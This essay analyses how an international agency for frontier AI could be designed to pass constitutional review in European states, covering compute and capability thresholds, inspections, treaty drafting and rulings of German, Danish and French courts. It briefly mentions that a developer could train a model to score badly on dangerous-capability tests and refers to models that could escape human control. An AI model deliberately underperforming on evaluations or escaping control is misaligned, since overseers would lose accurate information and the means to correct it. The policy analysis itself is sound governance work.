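# Designing an International AI Agency to Withstand European Constitutional Review

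## The proposed agency and the courts that would examine it

An international agency for frontier AI would set rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models and check that states comply. No such agency exists, but more than twenty political leaders have asked for something like it, and researchers have drafted treaties for much stronger versions. A European state could join only as its constitution allows, and most European constitutions limit the powers that a government and its parliament may transfer to an international body. If a constitutional court in Germany or a parliamentary minority in Norway blocked the treaty, the agency would have no authority in that country.

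### The call of September 2026

On 21 September 2026 Alexander Stubb, president of Finland, and Jonas Gahr Støre, prime minister of Norway, launched a joint statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and outside evaluators who have enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments and regional organisations to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and members of the United Nations to build on existing mechanisms and explore an institution "able to set standards, enable verification, and convene states" when models cross capability thresholds.

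Twenty-two people signed, including Ursula von der Leyen for the European Commission and the leaders of Germany, Ireland, Denmark, Norway, Finland and the Netherlands. The leaders of France, Italy and Poland did not sign. Hindustan Times (2026) noted that the leaders of the United States, China and Britain did not sign either. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, added that Japan and India were also absent, and reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker his own global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency.

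The statement, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres has welcomed, is not binding. It creates no agency, sets no technical threshold and leaves every detail to later negotiation. A body that only published standards and called meetings could satisfy its literal terms. Such a body would take no power from national parliaments, and a court would find little to examine. The constitutional difficulty comes from whatever negotiators add to make verification work against a state or company that wants to hide something.

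Since September, European governments have mostly talked. EU leaders discussed AI informally in Dublin on 13 November, and telecommunications ministers met in Brussels on 1 December to discuss how to anticipate and reduce the risks of advanced AI, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Voices Support for Competitive European Satellite Solution, AI Cooperation* (2026). Hungary's proposals went furthest. According to 444.hu's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026), its science and technology minister, Zoltán Tanács, wants the EU to initiate an international agreement and proposes a team of EU experts who would join the development and testing of frontier models and could slow or halt a model they judged too risky. The Greek minister, Dimitris Papastergiou, made a more modest proposal, reported in Newsit.gr's *Παπαστεργίου*, that the EU's AI Office use public computing centres to check companies' safeguards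 independently. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, pointed to the EU's existing powers. Infostart's *Uniós biztos* (2026) quotes her as saying that the AI Act bars providers from continuing to develop, sell or use a model whose systemic risk is unacceptable, and that the Commission will enforce that rule in full.

Tanács's expert team would be an EU body based on the EU's existing treaties. A global agency would have no such foundation, so its founders would have to write every power into a new treaty and have that treaty ratified under each country's constitution.

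### Four steps of power

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest text for a strong agency. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit whose researchers argue that superhuman AI built with present methods would probably kill everyone. The agreement is drafted article by article, with a commentary on precedents. It would create a technical body under a Director-General and, above that, an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for it does not exist. Few negotiators would accept the whole draft, but it is useful as an upper limit because it contains nearly every power that anyone has proposed for such an agency.

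Those powers, from least to most likely to count as a transfer of sovereign powers, are collecting information, setting thresholds, inspecting sites, and ordering a company to stop. A state transfers sovereign powers when it gives an international body authority that only the state's own organs could otherwise exercise on its territory. The clearest line is in Article 115 of Norway's constitution, which requires a special majority for such a transfer but exempts organisations whose decisions affect Norway purely under international law. The exemption covers an agency that can only tell Norway what its obligations are, but not one that can tell a company in Oslo what to do.

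Collecting information usually doesn't cross that line. Under the draft, each state must give the technical body a register of every chip cluster with more capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025), within 120 days and then at least every 90 days. It must also report each training run above 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP, the usual count of computation) before the run begins, and include all the training code and data. The state gathers this material from companies under its own law. Scher and colleagues trace the practice back to the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose parties gave each other inventories of their warships. A company might well object to handing over all its training code, but more on grounds of trade secrets and property than of sovereignty.

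The thresholds are a harder case. The draft prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and requires approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. A parliament that ratified the treaty would have approved those numbers, but the Director-General may change them at once where waiting "poses a security risk", and the change stands for thirty days before the Executive Council must confirm it. There is a decent technical reason for allowing quick changes. On past trends, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability to a third each year, so after two years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what had once taken nine times as much. The draft restricts the research behind that trend, though its drafters expect some progress to continue. Legally, much depends on whether a change binds companies directly. Suppose the Director-General lowers the limit to 10²³ while a Finnish company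 is halfway through a run of 3 × 10²³. If Finland must first amend its own regulations, the new limit reaches the company only through a Finnish authority. If the limit binds the company immediately, an international official has in effect legislated in Finland.

Inspections would bring foreign officials onto a state's territory. The draft provides for continuous on-site verification at every facility on a state's register, with inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and possibly devices that let the Executive Council disable chips remotely. It also allows challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a site that another party suspects. The host state must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision, and until it does, officials of another state may inspect people and vehicles that leave. Constitutions normally reserve the power to enter a building against the owner's will,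 or to search people at the gate, for the state's own police and judges. The French Constitutional Council took this view of investigations on French soil in its 1999 ruling on the International Criminal Court.

Orders to stop training raise the constitutional problem most clearly. The draft allows the technical body to "issue an order to pause a training run" when monitoring reveals worrying capabilities, and no run above 10²² FLOP may start without written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility. The draft does not specify whether a pause order goes to the state or directly to the company. The difference would matter to a French or German court, because an order to the company would restrict its property and business without a decision by any national authority, and it is not clear that any national court could annul it.

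The four steps are only a rough guide, because who acts under a power and whom the act binds matter more than the power's place in the order. For example, a challenge inspection that German police carry out at the agency's request intrudes less on German sovereignty than a threshold that immediately binds German companies.

Under Article XIV of the draft, amendments take effect once the Executive Council agrees on them, and other parties may only submit recommendations. This would be hard to reconcile with Article 11 of the Italian constitution, which accepts limits on sovereignty "on conditions of equality with other States". It would also raise difficulties before the French Constitutional Council, which has required a constitutional amendment before France gave up its veto in matters inherent to national sovereignty. The version on the website If Anyone Builds It is easier to defend on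 voting rights because it gives every party a vote in a yearly conference and creates a 15-member council with ten elected seats. However, it too lets the Director-General change thresholds for thirty days.

European constitutions matter to an agreement between the United States and China partly because Scher and colleagues want to monitor the whole chip supply chain. They point out that a single company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the lithography machines on which the most advanced chips depend. Europe also has its own data centres, and the draft's argument for a halt fails if any country with enough chips stays outside the agreement.

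### From signature to judgment

A treaty becomes binding in stages. Signature settles the text and obliges a state not to defeat the treaty's purpose while it decides whether to ratify. The state binds itself by ratifying, usually after its parliament has approved the treaty by a law or a resolution. Even then, the treaty may create duties only between states. A rule or decision has direct effect when it binds companies and people without any further national act, and countries differ on how easily treaties can have this effect. Under Article 93 of the Dutch constitution, treaty provisions and decisions of international institutions whose content can bind everyone do so once the government has published them. Under Article 29.6 of the Irish constitution, no international agreement becomes part of domestic law unless parliament so decides.

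Constitutional review is a court's or parliamentary committee's examination of whether the treaty, or the law approving it, is compatible with the constitution. If an objection comes before ratification, the state can still amend its constitution, seek changes to the treaty, or stay out. After ratification, a state cannot use its domestic law to excuse breaking the treaty under the law of treaties, and it can escape on constitutional grounds only if joining plainly broke a fundamental rule about who may conclude treaties. If a court strikes down the law approving the treaty at that stage, the state is still bound by the treaty but unable to comply with it. The agency could then lose access to the country's data centres in the middle of an investigation.

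For a treaty that transfers powers to a body outside the EU, the routes in nine countries are as follows. (Where the Union itself would join, the EU's Court of Justice can review the agreement as well.)

| Country | Main provisions | Who can raise the question | When | Majority for a transfer | If the treaty fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Basic Law, Arts 24(1), 59(2) | Federal government, a state government, a quarter of the Bundestag; state organs defending their own powers; anyone claiming a breach of their own basic rights | Once parliament has passed the approving law, even before the President signs it; also later | Majority of votes cast; two-thirds of both chambers if the treaty is closely tied to the EU and alters the substance of the Basic Law | New law, or an amendment by two-thirds of both chambers; no amendment may touch the core in Art 79(3) |
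| France | Constitution, Arts 53, 54; 1946 Preamble, para. 15 | President, prime minister, president of either house, 60 deputies or 60 senators | Before ratification | Ordinary majority if there is no conflict | Amendment first (Art 89): both houses, then a referendum or three-fifths of the votes in a joint session |
| Italy | Constitution, Arts 11, 80 | Any judge in a pending case; a region defending its own powers | After publication of the approving law | Ordinary majority | The offending provision of the law lapses; Italy stays bound abroad unless it renegotiates or leaves |
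| Ireland | Constitution, Arts 5, 15.2, 29.4–29.6 | President, for a bill (Art 26); anyone with standing, in the High Court | Bills before signature; lawsuits before or after ratification | Ordinary majority | Change to the implementing law where that cures the defect; otherwise a referendum |
| Denmark | Constitutional Act, s. 20 | Citizens with a sufficient legal interest, in the ordinary courts | After parliament has passed the approving law | Five-sixths of all members, or an ordinary majority and then a referendum | Stay out, or amend under s. 88: two parliaments with an election between them, then a referendum |
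| Norway | Constitution, Arts 26, 115 | Parliament, by asking the Supreme Court for an opinion (Art 83); anyone with a legal interest, in court | Opinion before consent; lawsuits usually after | Three-quarters, with two-thirds of members present; ordinary majority for minor transfers | Obtain the three-quarters, or amend under Art 121: two-thirds, after an election |
| Finland | Constitution, ss. 74, 94, 95 | Parliament, through its Constitutional Law Committee | Before parliament consents; courts later, only in cases of evident conflict (s. 106) | Two-thirds of votes cast if the transfer is significant for sovereignty; otherwise an ordinary majority | Obtain the two-thirds or renegotiate; no majority may endanger the constitution's democratic foundations |
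| Poland | Constitution, Arts 90, 133(2), 188, 191 | President before ratification; afterwards also the prime minister, 50 deputies, 30 senators and others | Before or after ratification | Two-thirds in each chamber, or a national referendum | Before ratification, amend first; afterwards the provision loses force at home |
| Netherlands | Constitution, Arts 91, 92, 120 | Government and parliament, with the Council of State's advice; no court | Before parliament approves | Ordinary majority; two-thirds of votes cast in each house if the treaty conflicts with the constitution | No ratification without the two-thirds; Art 120 bars the courts from reviewing it |

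In several of these countries, the parliamentary majority a treaty needs depends on how lawyers classify it. With all 169 members of the Norwegian parliament present, an ordinary majority is 85 votes and a three-quarters majority is 127, so 43 opponents can block a transfer of powers that requires three-quarters. An ordinary majority is enough for transfers that lawyers call "not very intrusive", a category that constitutional practice created and the Supreme Court accepted in a 2021 opinion on EU railway rules. In Finland, the classification determines whether a treaty needs a bare majority or two-thirds. In Denmark, 30 of the 179 members can force a referendum. A government that wants to join will therefore try hard to find a version of the agency that its lawyers can place in the category with the lower threshold.

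The Unified Patent Court, which EU states set up by treaty to hear patent disputes, shows how national constitutional requirements can delay an international body. Denmark could not get the required five-sixths of its parliament to support the treaty, so it held a referendum in May 2014, and voters approved it. In Germany, the Bundestag passed the approving law in March 2017 without dissent, but with only a few dozen members present. A single lawyer filed a constitutional complaint, and the President withheld his signature. In February 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court declared the law void because two-thirds of the Bundestag's members had not voted for it. The patent court opened in June 2023, more than six years after the Bundestag's first vote. A similar delay to an AI agency would span several generations of models, and developers could hide dangerous training runs in the meantime.

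In November 2022, Ireland's Supreme Court held in *Costello v Government of Ireland* that the state could not ratify the EU's trade agreement with Canada under Irish law as it then stood, because awards of the agreement's investment tribunals would have been enforceable almost automatically. A majority of the judges also explained how amending the Arbitration Act would solve the problem without a change to the treaty or a referendum. Drafters of an AI treaty would do well to look for such changes to domestic law before signing.

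Dutch and Italian courts are the least likely to block a treaty before it takes effect. Dutch courts are not allowed to review treaties, and Italian courts can review the law approving a treaty only once that law is in force, which is the worst time for the agency. In Poland, the standing of the Constitutional Tribunal is also in dispute. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2021 that a panel including an irregularly elected judge was not a tribunal established by law.

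### Six features and what they cost

These limits, taken together, suggest six features for an agency that European states could join and stay in:

- A closed list of powers: the treaty names everything the agency may do, and the agency may do nothing else.
- Action through national authorities: the agency's decisions bind states, and a domestic body in each state applies them to companies.
- Judicial warrants: a judge gives permission before anyone enters and searches premises against the occupier's will.
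- Remedies: a company or person whom a measure harms can challenge it before an independent tribunal.
- Parliamentary approval of a wider mandate: the agency gains no substantial new task or power over a state until that state's parliament agrees.
- A right to leave: a state can withdraw after a fixed period of notice.

Each of them reduces the agency's effectiveness, and two measures help to show how much. Verification strength is the chance that the agency or its members detect and prove a serious violation before it is complete, that is, before the model exists. Response speed is the time from a first alarm to secured evidence, and from there to a binding order. A warrant mostly affects the first interval, while an appeal that suspends an order affects the second.

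How much a delay matters depends on the size of the hidden cluster and on the threshold. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100 chips, running at half their theoretical capacity, need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, the prohibited level. If computation grows in proportion to the number of chips, a secret cluster of 1,600 would reach that level in about a week, and one of 16,000 in under 18 hours. The draft's 24-hour deadline for access is too slow for the larger cluster, so only earlier detection would help. Earlier detection is plausible at that size, because the drafters think intelligence services can probably find sites with around 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000. A 1,600-chip cluster is hard to find and finishes in a week, so waiting two days for a judge would be a serious loss. If the prohibition were set at 10²⁶ FLOP, the same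 cluster would need two years, and the two days would hardly matter.

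## A closed list of powers

With a closed list of powers, a parliament knows when it votes how much authority it is giving away, and a judge can later compare what the agency did with what the parliament approved. But frontier AI changes faster than treaties do, so a list that is precise when the treaty is signed may fail to cover the dangerous cases a few years later.

### What the courts require

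The German rule dates from the challenge to the Maastricht Treaty, which founded the European Union. The Federal Constitutional Court (1993) required the approving law to define the transferred powers, and the programme they serve, clearly enough for parliament to take responsibility for them. Maastricht passed that test even though it put Germany on a path to a common currency. Each further step depended either on conditions that parliament could foresee or on later consent by the German government, which parliament could influence, so the judges saw no "automatism" beyond anyone's control. By the same reasoning, parliament can foresee a training threshold that falls by a fixed factor each year, as the AI treaty itself provides, but not one that an official may set wherever he thinks prudent.

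In its ruling on the Lisbon Treaty, the Federal Constitutional Court (2009) was stricter about open-ended powers. Germany may not transfer powers that let the recipient create further powers for itself, which German lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. The integration programme "must be sufficiently precise", and Germany may not give anyone a blanket authorisation, especially one that binds people directly. That case concerned the EU, which has its own article in the Basic Law, whereas an AI agency would fall under the older Article 24. The prohibition very probably applies to Article 24 too, because the court cited as one precedent for it its 1981 decision on Eurocontrol, an air-traffic organisation that Germany had joined under that article.

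The Lisbon judgment also names areas that are "particularly sensitive" for a democracy, including criminal law and the use of force by police and soldiers. States may harmonise criminal law only for specific cross-border problems and under restrictive conditions. Every deployment of German troops abroad needs the Bundestag's consent, and no treaty can change this. An agency that could define crimes, or send German soldiers to shut down a data centre abroad, would therefore fail constitutional review in Germany. A treaty could more safely oblige each state to make prohibited training runs a crime and let its parliament choose the penalties.

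Denmark's constitution allows a transfer of powers only "to a certain specified extent", in the translation that the Supreme Court of Denmark (2013) published with its judgment on the Lisbon Treaty. Harck and Olsen (1999), in *European Community—Maastricht Treaty*, list several other English versions, including one from the Danish foreign ministry, "to such extent as shall be provided by statute", which would require very little. The Supreme Court fixed the meaning in 1998, in a case that a group of citizens had brought over the Maastricht Treaty. Thomas (1998), in *Das Maastricht-Urteil des dänischen Obersten Gerichtshofs vom 6. April 1998*, translates the main passages of the judgment. The court held that the law approving a transfer must delimit the powers by field and by kind. The fields may be broad, the transfer need not be small, and some room for interpretation may remain, but the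 organisation may not determine the extent of its own powers.

Both courts would therefore accept a long list of strong powers more readily than a short, open-ended one. In 2013 the Supreme Court of Denmark added that the approving law need not fix the organisation's internal structure or voting rules, so a Danish court would care much more about what the agency can do than about who sits on its council.

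The 1998 plaintiffs had concentrated on Article 235 of the European Community treaty, which let the member governments unanimously adopt a measure that no other article gave them power to adopt, if it was necessary for one of the Community's objectives. According to Thomas, the judges upheld the article by reading it narrowly, so that a measure also had to fall within the activities laid down elsewhere in the treaty. The plaintiffs had documents suggesting that the Danish government had several times doubted whether Article 235 covered a measure, but Harck and Olsen note that it never acted on those doubts. A veto is a weak safeguard if ministers are reluctant to use it. Negotiators designing an AI agency should therefore leave out a similar gap-filling article, though they will be tempted to include one because nobody can predict the technology.

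Scher and colleagues' draft agreement for a strong agency is open-ended in this way. It would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or endangers verification, and they expect that the restrictions may eventually expand. If the agency could decide on the expansion, it would be defining the scope of its own authority.

### Implied powers

International law allows organisations broader powers than these constitutions do. In September 1948 an armed group in Jerusalem killed Folke Bernadotte, the UN's mediator, and the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the UN could claim compensation. The UN Charter did not mention such claims, but in its 1949 opinion, *Reparation for Injuries*, the court held that the UN could make one. It reasoned that an organisation also has the unwritten powers that are essential to its duties, which lawyers call implied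 powers. If a treaty gave the AI agency the duty "to prevent dangerous training runs" and contained little else, the agency's lawyers could argue that copying model weights, questioning engineers and reading electricity meters were all essential to that duty.

The International Court of Justice limited the doctrine in 1996. The World Health Organization (WHO) had asked whether a state that used nuclear weapons in war would break international law, given the effects on health. The judges voted 11 to 3 not to answer, according to the court's *Summary of the Advisory Opinion of 8 July 1996*. The WHO could deal with the health effects of nuclear weapons, but that work did not depend on whether using them was legal. The court explained that international organisations, unlike states, have no general competence. They have the powers that states give them to promote particular common interests,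 a rule the court called the "principle of speciality".

This limit would restrain an AI agency less than it restrained the WHO. The WHO lost because the legality of weapons lay outside its field, whereas almost anything the AI agency might want to do would concern AI. If the founders want to exclude implied powers, they have to do so in the treaty itself.

German law does not strictly require such a clause. The Federal Constitutional Court cited the 1949 opinion and accepted that institutions tend to read their own powers generously, and that a state must tolerate this once it joins. The court objects when institutions extend their powers, or decide without outside control what the treaty means. The clause is better understood as a precaution. It gives a government a clear answer when the opposition asks how far the agency could go, and it makes a later conflict with a national court less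 likely.

Such a conflict would be serious, because the German court claims the right to declare an act inapplicable in Germany if it exceeds the transferred powers. Danish courts claim a similar right against the EU. Thomas considers the Danish power largely theoretical, since a Danish court must first refer the question to the European Court of Justice and may then intervene only if the breach is evident. If the AI agency had no court of its own, there would be no such referral, so a vague power would be riskier for the agency than it has been for the EU.

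### A broad duty and narrow powers

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that a treaty can combine a broad prohibition with limited inspection powers. States parties may not develop or hold chemical weapons, and the definition covers any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The ban therefore already covers weapons made from poisons that nobody has yet invented. Routine verification, however, mostly follows three schedules of listed chemicals, with fixed quantity thresholds. For most Schedule 2 chemicals, a plant must be declared if it handles more than one tonne a year and is open to inspection above ten. Large plants that make unlisted organic chemicals face a lighter regime.

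In March 2018, a Novichok nerve agent was used in a poisoning in Salisbury, England. The agent was not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules, but using it still breached the convention. At Britain's request, the convention's inspectors analysed samples and confirmed which chemical it was. In November 2019 the parties agreed to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. For the 27 months between the poisoning and that change, the convention's ban applied to the agent, but its routine declarations and inspections did not.

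An AI treaty could have the same structure, with one difference. A chemical weapon is defined by what its owner intends, and a laboratory that means no harm has nothing to fear from the definition. A company may build a dangerous AI model with the best intentions, or without knowing that it is dangerous. The state's duty must therefore depend on what the model can do. A short version of the two main articles might read:

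> **Article 2.** Each state party shall prevent, everywhere under its jurisdiction, the development of any model that could enable mass killing or escape human control, whatever method its developer uses.
>
> **Article 6.** (1) The agency may:
> (a) receive the declarations that Annex A requires;
> (b) inspect registered facilities under Article 8 and suspected sites under Article 9;
> (c) ask a state party to explain a suspected breach of this treaty;
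> (d) require a state party to suspend a training run above the threshold in Annex C.
>
> (2) The agency has no other power over any state party, company or person. No one may infer such a power from the purposes of this treaty, from Article 2 or from the agency's practice.
>
> (3) The agency may employ staff, make contracts, hold property and claim compensation for injury to itself or its staff.
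>
> (4) "Training run" means all computation used to create or modify a model, at any site and by any person, including computation that produces its training data.

Article 2 is vague, because no one can say exactly when a model "could escape human control". A court can tolerate the vagueness because the article gives the agency no authority. Germany would promise the other states a result, and the Bundestag would decide by ordinary legislation what German companies must do to achieve it. The arrangement fails if the agency can issue binding findings that a state has breached Article 2, because the agency would then be deciding what the vague words mean. Under the sample clause, the agency can only ask for an explanation, after which the other states must take up the dispute themselves, which is slower.

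Paragraph 3 of Article 6 deals with the problem the UN faced in 1948. Without paragraph 3, the ban on implied powers could leave the agency unable to rent an office or claim compensation for a murdered inspector. Paragraph 2 mentions practice because, under the general law of treaties, what all parties accept over the years can influence how a treaty is read. Paragraph 2 still cannot stop the parties from agreeing on a new reading, and it will do little if the agency alone decides what its powers are. An independent tribunal should make the final decision on what the list covers.

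A list based on computation can fail in several ways. For example, developers could evade the threshold by dividing up their work, which is why the definition in paragraph 4 is broad.

### How a threshold ages

Suppose that Annex C sets the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure in California's 2025 law on frontier models. This number is definite enough that a parliament can understand what it covers and a company can calculate in advance whether a training run will exceed it. But better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed to reach a given capability. If a capability requires 10²⁶ FLOP today and that requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will require 10²⁶ / *r*ᵗ FLOP after *t* years.

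The best-known estimate of that factor comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024), which compared language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the computation needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which is close to a threefold fall each year. The uncertainty range of five to fourteen months corresponds to annual factors of about 5.3 to 1.8. The data end before developers began to train models extensively to reason step by step, so a sixfold annual fall is a reasonable pessimistic case.

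The effect on inspectors is easier to see as a number of chips. The last column below again assumes H100 chips running at half their theoretical capacity and a developer willing to wait 100 days.

| Situation | Computation for the same capability | H100 chips for a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|
| When the threshold is set | 10²⁶ FLOP | 11,700 |
| Two years later, threefold fall each year | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,300 |
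| Two years later, sixfold fall each year | 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 325 |

After two years, a developer could therefore reach the capability that worried the negotiators with between a ninth and a thirty-sixth of the computation. The run would be legal under Annex C, and the agency could not order its suspension. It would also be much harder to notice, because intelligence services might miss a site with so few chips.

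Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴, and they describe models of this scale as near the frontier in 2025. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have missed both models, since it is 25 times the first figure and 20 times the second.

Slow ratification makes this worse. If six years passed between signature and the first inspections, about as long as the Unified Patent Court took to open after the Bundestag's first vote, a threefold annual fall would bring the relevant figure down to 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. Negotiators could write a declining threshold for each calendar year into Annex C, and the German court's reasoning on monetary union suggests that it would accept such a schedule. But the schedule would depend on a forecast. If it assumed a threefold annual fall and the true rate was sixfold, the threshold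 would be 16 times too high after four years. If progress slowed instead, the schedule would soon cover harmless models. Someone would eventually have to correct the number, and the rules on widening the mandate would govern how.

Distributed training creates a different problem. A large run once had to take place in one building because the chips exchanged data constantly. In 2023 Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips work separately and combine their results only occasionally. In their experiments with eight groups, it matched ordinary training while exchanging 500 times less data. A year later the company Prime Intellect trained a model with ten billion parameters on machines spread over three continents. That run used only about 6 × 10²² FLOP, far less than any frontier model, so it does not prove that the method would work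 as well at 10²⁵ FLOP.

If it does, a list that covers "facilities" becomes easy to evade. The draft agreement requires registration only above 16 H100 chips. A developer who needed 1,300 chips could rent about 80 rooms with 16 chips in each, and 325 chips would fit into about 20 rooms, ignoring any efficiency lost by separating them. The definition in the sample clause solves the legal problem by adding up the computation across sites and owners, but it does not help anyone find the rooms. To find them, the agency would need records of chip sales or of data traffic between sites. Since Article 6 excludes implied powers, the declarations in Annex A must mention those records from the start.

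Developers can also make a model more capable after its main training by fine-tuning it, giving it tools such as a web browser, or letting it compute for longer before it answers. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, surveyed such techniques and estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same gain. Most of the techniques were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a twentyfold one, while fine-tuning typically cost less than one percent as much as the original training. At the upper end, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP could perform on some tasks like one trained with 10²⁶. That example is closer to a worst case than to an average, because the gains were specific to particular tests and those from different techniques cannot simply be multiplied together.

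Paragraph 4 of the sample clause counts fine-tuning and the computation used to produce training data. The latter matters because a small model can learn from a large model's answers with little computation of its own. The paragraph does not count tools or the computation a finished model uses to answer questions. To control those, the agency would need a power over how companies use existing models, which would reach far more businesses than a power over training. It is probably better to leave the risk they pose to the state's duty under Article 2, although no international inspector would then routinely look for it.

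### Thresholds based on capability

The leaders' statement of September 2026 refers to capability thresholds. These avoid most of the problems above, since a model that can design a new pathogen is equally dangerous whether it was trained with 10²⁶ FLOP or 10²⁴, in one building or eighty. States also would not need to lower the treaty's threshold every year.

Capability thresholds are also harder to verify, because a capability can be measured only once there is a model to test. A computation threshold lets an inspector act on the size of a cluster and the planned length of a run, whereas a model may cross a capability threshold late in training, or be found to have crossed it only months after release. Developers can test unfinished versions during training, but someone who is hiding the whole run will not do so.

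Capability thresholds are also less definite. To apply a threshold such as "able to help a novice make a biological weapon", someone has to choose the novice, the weapon and the amount of help. Test results depend on how hard the testers try and what tools they give the model, and a developer could train a model to do badly on the relevant questions. Whoever writes the test largely decides which models fall under the treaty. If the agency writes it, and a result above some score lets the agency stop a company, then the agency determines the extent of its own powers, which both the German and the Danish courts forbid.

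The Danish court allows broad categories and some discretion, so a treaty could take a middle position by naming four or five dangerous capabilities and fixing the test and passing score for each in an annex. But published tests also become outdated, because developers can train on them and models eventually reach the maximum score. The EU's AI Act classifies general-purpose models by their capabilities but presumes that a model has the relevant capabilities once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP.

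Each kind of threshold should probably support a different power. The power to suspend a run should depend on computation, because suspension has serious consequences for a company, which needs to know in advance whether the power applies to it. A test result could trigger the weaker power to ask the state for an explanation. If tests showed that small models had become dangerous, the parties would have evidence for lowering the computation threshold. Until they acted, the agency would gain no authority over companies, but a dangerous model below the threshold would escape a suspension order.

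### Leaving out military sites

Many governments would add a clause exempting military sites from all the listed powers. German constitutional law does not require this. The Federal Constitutional Court reserves the decision to deploy troops to the Bundestag, but admitting an inspector to a barracks is not a deployment. Germany has also long been a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, which has no exemption for military sites. The pressure for an exemption comes from defence ministries, and there are recent precedents for giving in to it. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI excludes national defence.

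Exempting military sites could greatly weaken the treaty. Military data centres use the same chips as civilian ones, so a state that wanted to break the treaty could train its model on a military base. Verification there would depend entirely on what foreign intelligence services could detect. The exemption might also encourage violations, since companies with a secret project would have a reason to offer it to the army. Germany's armed forces are unlikely to train a frontier model in secret, but the exemption would apply to every party, including the United States and China.

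Defenders of the exclusion can reply that the states with the largest military programmes would not join without it, and that a treaty covering civilian companies is better than none. That may well be true, since private companies train most of today's frontier models. The reply is more convincing if the exclusion limits only the agency's powers in Article 6 and leaves Article 2 untouched, so that secret training on a military base remains a breach that other states can expose and punish.

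Nuclear safeguards offer a model for a further improvement. Under the standard agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency, a state may withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as submarine reactors. It must first make an arrangement with the agency, keep it informed of the total quantity withdrawn, and return the material to inspection when that use ends. An AI treaty could likewise exempt declared military activities instead of places, and require each state to report how many advanced chips it has moved into exempt use. Other governments would then have good reason to question a declaration that did not fit the number of chips, such as 12,000 chips for a base declared to be for logistics.

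This works for large numbers of chips, but a few hundred are easy to explain on a modern base. If requirements fall sixfold each year, 325 chips would be enough after two years. The exclusion therefore becomes riskier at the same rate as the threshold becomes outdated. If the parties cannot avoid the exclusion, the treaty should at least set a date on which it lapses unless they renew it.

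## Acting through national authorities

Under the sample Article 6, the agency may require a state to suspend a training run. The treaty could instead let it send the order straight to the company, as the European Commission does when it fines firms for fixing prices. A direct order reaches the company sooner, takes the same form in every country and involves fewer intermediaries. But it has direct effect, which can make the special majorities and constitutional amendments described earlier necessary.

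If the agency is allowed to address only states, each state's authority receives the agency's requests and carries them out under national law. A company in Oslo then gets its order from a Norwegian official, and a Norwegian court can annul the order. The agency has no legal power over the company and depends on officials who may be slow, indiscreet or sympathetic to the company.

### The French decision on the International Criminal Court

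The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people for genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity, and its Prosecutor has to collect evidence in countries where he has no police force. In December 1998 the French president and prime minister asked the Constitutional Council whether France could ratify the ICC's statute. The Council ruled in *98-408 DC* (1999) that France had to amend its constitution first, which it later did. The Council had three objections, two of which have little bearing on AI. The statute disregarded the immunities of presidents, ministers and members of parliament, and it could oblige France to surrender someone whom a French amnesty or limitation period protected. The third objection concerned the Prosecutor's own investigations on French soil.

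For each power over investigations and cases, the judges asked whether it infringed the "essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty".

| Power in the ICC statute | Who acts | Ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning, taking evidence, searches and seizures at the ICC's request (Part IX) | French authorities, under French procedure | Accepted |
| Investigating in France when no French authority is able to carry out a request (Art 57(3)(d)) | The Prosecutor, with permission from ICC judges | Accepted |
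| Taking over a case that a state is shielding from justice or cannot pursue (Art 17) | The ICC | Accepted |
| Interviewing people and examining public places while the French system works normally (Art 99(4)) | The Prosecutor, with no French authority present | Refused |

Searches and seizures are the most intrusive measures in the table, and they passed constitutional review because French officials would carry them out. If a fundamental principle of French law ruled out the method the ICC requested, France could consult the court about another one. It could also postpone some requests and withhold evidence that concerned its national security.

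The power that failed was much milder. Under Article 99(4) the Prosecutor could not force anyone to do anything. He could talk to a willing witness or look round a public place. The Constitutional Council held that, "in the absence of special circumstances", doing even this without the competent French authorities was liable to infringe French sovereignty. (The published English translation reads as if the objection applied even where the French system had broken down, but that would contradict the paragraph before it, which accepts solo investigations in exactly that case.)

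An AI inspector who recorded an engineer's voluntary statement in a Paris café would therefore violate this limit, and one who walked alone through a private data hall would violate it more seriously. An escort solves the problem, though it may matter who the escort is. The ICC case was about criminal evidence, so the authorities in question were judicial. An official from a French AI regulator would probably be enough for a routine inspection. But if France makes prohibited training runs a crime, as the previous section suggested states should, the escort for a suspected site should include a police officer who answers to a prosecutor.

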